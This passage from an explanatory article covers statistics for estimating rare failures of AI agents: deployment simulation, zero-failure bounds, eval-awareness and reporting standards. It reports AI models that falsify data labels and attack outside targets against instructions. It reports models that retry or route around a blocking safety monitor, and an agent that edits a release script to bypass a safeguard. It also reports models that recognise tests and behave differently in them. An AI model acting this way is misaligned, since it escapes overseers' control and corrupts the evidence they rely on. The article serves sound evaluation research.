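| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error factor of 1.5 across several releases, with the largest errors about ten times that.

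The team registered its first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release. The forecasts in the table are new ones that the team registered after the release, once it had made the simulation more realistic. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day, so the results couldn't influence these forecasts.

A simple alternative is to assume that every rate will stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. This alternative is hard to beat because many rates hardly changed between the two models. The simulation was closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

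The most relevant comparison for fixed tasks is with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of real prompts that had caused misbehaviour in earlier models. Over three releases, 13 rates for disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases. The challenging prompts did so in seven, barely better than chance. In three of their six misses, the prompts showed no change because no model failed on any of the extremism prompts. Running those prompts more times might have revealed a difference.

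The simulation estimated the size of the rates more accurately than the challenging prompts in six of nine categories for GPT-5.4. The difference was just statistically significant (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues had corrected a mistake in the comparison after seeing the results, so they don't treat this as confirmation.

### Where the forecasts went wrong

A forecast can be wrong because users bring different requests to the new model, or because the simulation differs from the real service. To separate these two causes, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would reproduce the real rates, so any difference beyond chance comes from the simulation. They then measured the effect of the change in requests by comparing these results with those from replaying GPT-5.2's conversations.

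Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. Without them, the worst error factor would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between how their software and the real service generated responses, which they have since fixed. This is encouraging for using old conversations, but they warn that the result may not hold if a new model can do things its predecessor couldn't, because users will then ask for different things.

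OpenAI says the method also can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

The lowest detectable rate is higher for misbehaviour that nobody has thought to look for. The team assumed that its audit would notice any new type that appeared at least ten times in the 700,000 conversations. Even then, the audit could rule out only new types that occur in more than about one in 35,000 conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could sample risky conversations more often and correct for the oversampling, as in importance sampling.

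Outside researchers can't see private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Estimates from 100,000 of these conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They were also less accurate in predicting which of two models would misbehave more, and were right 64% of the time. WildChat is still useful to an auditor with no other data, at least for chat. Nobody has tested whether public data would work as well for agents.

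### Replaying the work of agents

An agent's next action depends on files and services that may have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased agent access to the live systems could cause the harm the tester wants to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second model to produce the tools' responses. That model had access to the original run and could run commands in a copy of the code from that time, look up past tool responses, and read from network services without changing anything.

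The test used about 120,000 runs of the coding agent Codex by OpenAI employees. A judge model received a real continuation and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. The judge wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when it was produced without the extra information, and 49.5% of the time when it was produced with all of it, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

When GPT-5.4 repeated its own work in this simulation, its rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. This is good evidence that the simulation works for common behaviours, but weaker evidence that it works for rare ones. A simulated run can look realistic and still lack the unusual condition that triggers a failure, such as a full disk or a service that stops responding halfway through a command.

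OpenAI later simulated more than 54,000 Codex tasks and found about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour with GPT-6 Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol. A sample this large is useful for comparing overall rates, but a failure that never appears in 54,000 randomly chosen tasks could still occur in one of every 18,000.

### When the model recognises a test

Another advantage of replayed conversations over tests that people write is that they look like real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of simulated ones.

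*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real situations. We might expect the opposite, because models could behave better when they think someone is testing them, which would make measured failure rates too low.

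Telling an agent only that it was in a test did not significantly change its performance, but telling it the test's purpose did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose shifted performance in opposite directions. Hsu and Arnesen suggest that wrong guesses about a test's purpose may explain the gap. Every run of the ledger task starts with the same clues about the task's purpose, so repeating it would not average out this kind of error.

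### Combining the two designs

A company deciding whether to release an agent needs the average failure rate over real use, so it should run the agent in as many real situations as it can, once in each. A developer checking whether a fix worked should repeat the task that showed the failure. Someone who knows of a dangerous situation can combine the two approaches to estimate how much that situation adds to the overall failure rate.

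For the agent that fails 5% of the time in one situation out of 1,000, a tester could search 30,000 records of real use and find 30 cases of that dangerous situation, then run the agent 400 times in copies of those cases and see 20 failures. Multiplying 30/30,000 by 20/400 gives an estimated failure rate of 5 in 100,000, with a relative error of about 28% if the agent is equally likely to fail in every case. Running the agent in randomly chosen situations would take about 250,000 runs for the same precision. But the estimate covers only the situation the tester knew about, and failures in other situations could make the total rate higher.

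To show that failure rates on fixed tasks hold in real use, a developer would have to register forecasts based on those rates before release and then compare the forecasts with the rates in real use, for several models and kinds of failure. Even if the forecasts didn't match the real rates, developers could still use the fixed tasks to choose between versions if halving the failure rate on the tasks reliably went with halving it in real use.

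A tester with no data on real use can at least check whether the failure rate stays about the same when the task changes slightly. For the ledger task, the tester could write 50 versions with different file names, folder layouts and wordings. If their failure rates are all within a factor of two or three of each other, the original rate is probably a fair guide to similar jobs. But at one failure in 100,000 runs, seeing ten failures per version would take about 50 million runs. The tester would have to measure a more common mistake instead, such as deleting any file that the instruction didn't mention, and assume that the loss of ledger.db depends on the details of the task in the same way.

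## What published reports of few or no failures establish

Developers often report that a test produced no failures. As Reichherzer and colleagues point out, zero failures give only an upper limit on the failure rate. Readers can calculate that limit if the report gives the number of runs.

The table does this for several published counts. Reichherzer and colleagues cite two of them, one from a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini trained not to scheme, and one from OpenAI's December 2024 report on its model o1. The Anthropic count pools many cybersecurity tests. The others come from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which includes results from Apollo Research and UK AISI. Rates are per 100,000 runs, with 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals that are one-sided where there were no failures.

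| Failure | Count | Observed rate | Interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| o4-mini version grades work wrongly | 0 of 2,800 | 0 | 0 to 107 |
| o1 flagged for deception | about 170 of 100,000 | 170 | 145 to 198 |
| Anthropic models reach real outside systems | 3 of 141,006 | 2.1 | 0.4 to 6.2 |
| Astra falsifies data labels | 17 of 10,000 | 170 | 99 to 272 |
| Same task, with the harm explained | 0 of 20,000 | 0 | 0 to 15 |
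| Astra attacks outside targets, internet use forbidden | 2 of 500 | 400 | 48 to 1,440 |
| Astra flagged for serious misbehaviour in coding | 34 of 54,218 | 63 | 43 to 88 |
| Same tasks, flagged as part of a broader plan | 0 of 54,218 | 0 | 0 to 5.5 |

Zero failures in 2,800 runs is therefore compatible with a failure rate as high as about one in 930, if the runs were independent. This bound applies only to the mix of situations in that test. If the test had repeated 28 situations 100 times each, the upper bound for the wider population of such situations would be about 10%.

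Apollo's observed rate and the o1 rate are both 0.17%, but Apollo's is a per-task failure rate, while the o1 rate is the average rate at which a monitor flagged responses across 100,000 artificial prompts. If that monitor wrongly flagged one response in 1,000, more than half of the 170 flags would be false alarms.

Small changes to a task can change the failure rate by more than the width of these intervals, so a report of no failures under careful instructions is poor evidence of how often an agent fails under less careful ones. Astra falsified labels 17 times in Apollo's baseline runs but never in the 20,000 runs where the prompt explained how inaccurate data would cause harm. If the explanation had made no difference, the chance of all 17 failures falling in the baseline runs, which were a third of the total, would be about one in 130 million. In UK AISI's simulated cybersecurity challenges,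 Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

### Percentages without a number of runs

The results of another test in the Astra card are harder to interpret because the text doesn't give the number of runs. In this test, a second model called Auto-review had just blocked one of the agent's actions as unsafe, and the agent failed if it retried the action or found a way around the block. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 5% of runs, and in 0.3% it exploited gaps in a badly configured Auto-review. Astra made no such attempts.

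A reader can still work out the minimum number of runs. One failure in 285 runs would round to 0.4%, so a reported rate of 0.3% requires at least 286 runs. If Astra had the same number of runs as Sol, the upper bound on its failure rate is at most about 1%. The true number of runs may be much larger, which would make the bound much lower, but a reader can't tell from the percentages.

About 300 runs would be enough to show that Astra is better than Sol at respecting the block, because Sol would fail about 15 times and Astra never. If the two were equally likely to fail, all 15 failures would come from Sol only once in about 33,000 tests. For exploiting the gaps, however, there would be one failure against none, which is hardly evidence of a difference. A test of this size can therefore show a large improvement without showing that failures are rare.

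The card also gives a table of harmful outcomes in simulated workplaces. Astra's rate of destructive actions, the category closest to losing ledger.db, is 0.0%. The upper bound is 1.5% if there were no failures in 200 runs, and 0.15% if there were none in 2,000. There may also have been a failure, because one in 3,000 runs rounds to 0.0%. With OpenAI's standard instructions on when to ask for confirmation, all four models in the table have a rate of 0.0%, so these figures can't show which is safest.

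OpenAI revised the card six days after publication to say that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. This is a useful warning about the choice of tasks, but readers would still need the number of runs to know how much the result establishes for the tasks tested.

### Error bars and missing settings

Even when a chart has error bars, readers may misunderstand them. Arawjo (2026) writes in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that AI companies usually draw bars of one standard error on each side. Such a bar has about a 68% chance of containing the true value, but people tend to read it as almost certain to do so. When two equally long bars just touch, the p-value for the difference is about 0.16 if they show one standard error, which is well short of significance, and about 0.006 if they show 95% intervals.

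Many error bars have no clear label. Arawjo found that Scale AI gives a plus-or-minus figure labelled only as a "range" on its full leaderboard. Anthropic said it computed its error bars by resampling within problems, but did not say whether they were standard errors or confidence intervals. Epoch AI labelled its standard errors in only two views of its data. Arawjo found only one report with clearly labelled 95% intervals, from METR, a group that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete.

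Doubling the standard error on each side of an estimate gives a rough 95% interval for large benchmarks, but not for rare failures. In UK AISI's test with 2 failures in 500 runs, one standard error on each side gives a range of 0.1% to 0.7%, and two standard errors give −0.2% to 1.0%. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval extends to 1.4%.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at six leading conferences. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This figure is approximate because reviewers who assessed the same papers agreed only moderately on the review's questions overall. The review excludes reports that companies publish themselves, such as system cards.

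Settings are missing even more often. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the records lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. Temperature was missing for 94%. None of the results for agents included the evaluation plan or the limits placed on the agent. Some of these details may have been in the original reports and been lost when databases copied only the scores.

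Independent repetition could reveal such problems, but 98% of the model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of the cases. Some of these differences are due to chance, which the researchers' threshold does not account for. If a model answers half of all questions correctly, its scores on two different sets of 100 questions would differ by 5 percentage points or more about half the time.

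### Official guidance

Government bodies have begun to publish advice on testing AI models. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, was developed jointly by ten members, including the UK, the US and the European Union. It recommends running each item several times, reporting standard errors or intervals, checking automatic graders against human judgments, and keeping full logs with the model version and settings. For risk assessments, it suggests worst-case statistics instead of averages.

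Reports that followed these recommendations would include much of what current reports leave out. But the document excludes tests of agents, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and the interpretation of results. Although it says many of its practices apply to agents anyway, it has no rule for what a tester may claim after 2,800 runs without a failure.

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft guidance with *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers how to choose, run and report benchmark tests, including tests of agents. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University researchers object that the draft treats the number of runs per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement and reports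 to include the worst outcomes and the spread of severity, which an average can hide.

A second NIST publication, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, recommends that testers state whether they are estimating accuracy on a benchmark's own questions or on the wider population of similar questions. In its analysis of 22 models, some pairs of models differed significantly on the benchmark but not on the population. It also recommends a type of regression that estimates each question's difficulty along with each model's ability, and often gives narrower intervals. This regression won't help much if no run fails, because an ordinary fit then pushes the estimated failure rate to zero, and any other estimate has to come from assumptions made before the test.

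### Why testing alone can't certify very low rates

Other fields had this problem long before AI agents. According to Rabanser and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration's target is no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this at 95% confidence takes 3 billion flight hours without such an error, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

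Butler and Finelli argued in 1993 that this makes it infeasible to measure the reliability of life-critical software by testing. They also rejected running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates, because showing that the programs fail independently would itself take too much testing. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock did a similar calculation for self-driving cars. American driving led to about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

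Agents are easier to test than aircraft or cars because many copies can run at once, and the main limit is cost. At the 43 cents per coding run assumed earlier, a 95% upper bound of one in a million on the failure rate for a single task costs about 1.3 million dollars, and a bound of one in a billion costs about 1.3 billion.

Littlewood and Strigini, also in 1993, put the limit in terms of belief. Suppose a tester considers all failure rates from 0 to 1 equally likely before the test (a flat prior). After $n$ runs without a failure, the probability density of the rate $p$ is $(n+1)(1-p)^n$. The chance that the next $m$ runs will also be clean is then

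$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^m\,(n+1)(1-p)^n\,dp=\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

When $m=n$, this probability is almost exactly one half. After 2,800 clean runs, the chance that the next 2,800 are also clean is about 50%, and the chance that the next 28,000 are is about 9%. A record of clean runs therefore supports confident predictions only about a much smaller number of future runs.

### How much prior evidence can add

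An obvious objection is that nobody believes in the flat prior. It gives a 99.9% probability to failure rates above one in 1,000, which is absurdly pessimistic for an agent that has already done millions of jobs. Other starting beliefs lead to very different conclusions from the same 2,800 clean runs:

| Belief before the test | 95% upper bound | Chance that the next 2,800 runs are clean |
|---|---:|---:|
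| All rates equally likely | 1 in 930 | 50% |
| Every order of magnitude from one in a million up to 1 equally likely | 1 in 3,100 | 87% |
| Even odds that the agent never fails, otherwise all rates equally likely | 0 | 99.98% |

The last row's conclusion that the agent never fails is dangerous because it comes almost entirely from the assumption that the agent might be perfect. Under that assumption, a few thousand runs without a failure rule out nearly all of the alternatives, since most of them are failure rates so high that the agent would have failed by then.

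A more cautious method uses only one prior belief and assumes the worst about everything else. Reliability engineers call it conservative Bayesian inference. Suppose the tester has confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$. After $n$ clean runs, the confidence that the rate is at most some higher value $b$ is at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-b)^n}.$$

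The worst case is that the rate is exactly $\varepsilon$ if the belief is right and just above $b$ if it is wrong. With 90% prior confidence in a rate of at most one in 100,000, 2,800 clean runs give 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 3,600. With 50% prior confidence, the same runs give 95% confidence only that it is below one in 940, which is hardly better than using no prior evidence. Prior confidence in the agent therefore helps much only when it is high, and confidence that high needs strong justification.

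Knowing how a failure happens can justify more confidence than a clean record alone. If the tester makes ledger.db read-only and the agent has no permission to change that, the agent can't delete the file with an ordinary command, and the tester doesn't need 300,000 runs to show it. A developer who has found and removed the cause of a failure also has better grounds for confidence than a run of successes would provide.

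A read-only file is safe only if the agent can't remove the protection, and that also needs evidence. In OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks, a safeguard allowed software releases only from the main version of the code. When the user asked for an emergency release from an unreviewed version, Astra edited the release script to permit an exception. Any safety argument that relied on that safeguard would have been wrong, and 2,800 runs of a task that gave the agent no reason to bypass it would not have revealed the mistake.

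Prior evidence from other tests has a similar weakness, because an agent may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. For this reason, and because it had only three days to test, Apollo doesn't regard its low failure counts as substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. More runs would narrow the interval for the simulated task, but they wouldn't show whether the agent behaves the same way when it doesn't recognise a test.

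Prior evidence is still worth using. A tester can report the bound from the runs alone, then state the extra assumption and the tighter bound it gives. Readers who reject the assumption can use the first bound.

### What a usable report states

A report on the ledger task could contain everything a reader needs in a short table:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Failure definition | ledger.db is missing, or any record in it has changed, when the run ends |
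| Tasks | One fixed starting folder and instruction, chosen because of an earlier incident |
| Runs per task | 30,000 started, 29,996 graded, 4 crashed |
| Count | No confirmed failures; people read the 2 runs that the grader flagged and found the file intact |
| Interval and type | One-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson upper bound of 10 in 100,000, or 31 if all 4 crashes count as failures |
| Grader error | The grader caught 90 of 100 planted failures, which raises the bound from 10 to 11 in 100,000 |
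| Settings | Dated model version, agent software, temperature, reasoning effort, memory and time limits, a new seed for each run, dates of testing |
| Stopping rule | 30,000 runs fixed in advance; no earlier test of this version discarded |

If there are many tasks, the report should also state how the tester chose them, give the count for each task, and specify whether the interval applies only to those tasks or to a wider population of tasks.

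If a report gives the number of failures and the number of runs but no interval, as with Apollo's 0 of 20,000, readers can calculate the interval themselves. It matters more if a report omits how many failures the grader missed, or whether the tester chose when to stop based on the results, because readers can't work these out. A developer who can't publish the tasks for security reasons can still publish this information.
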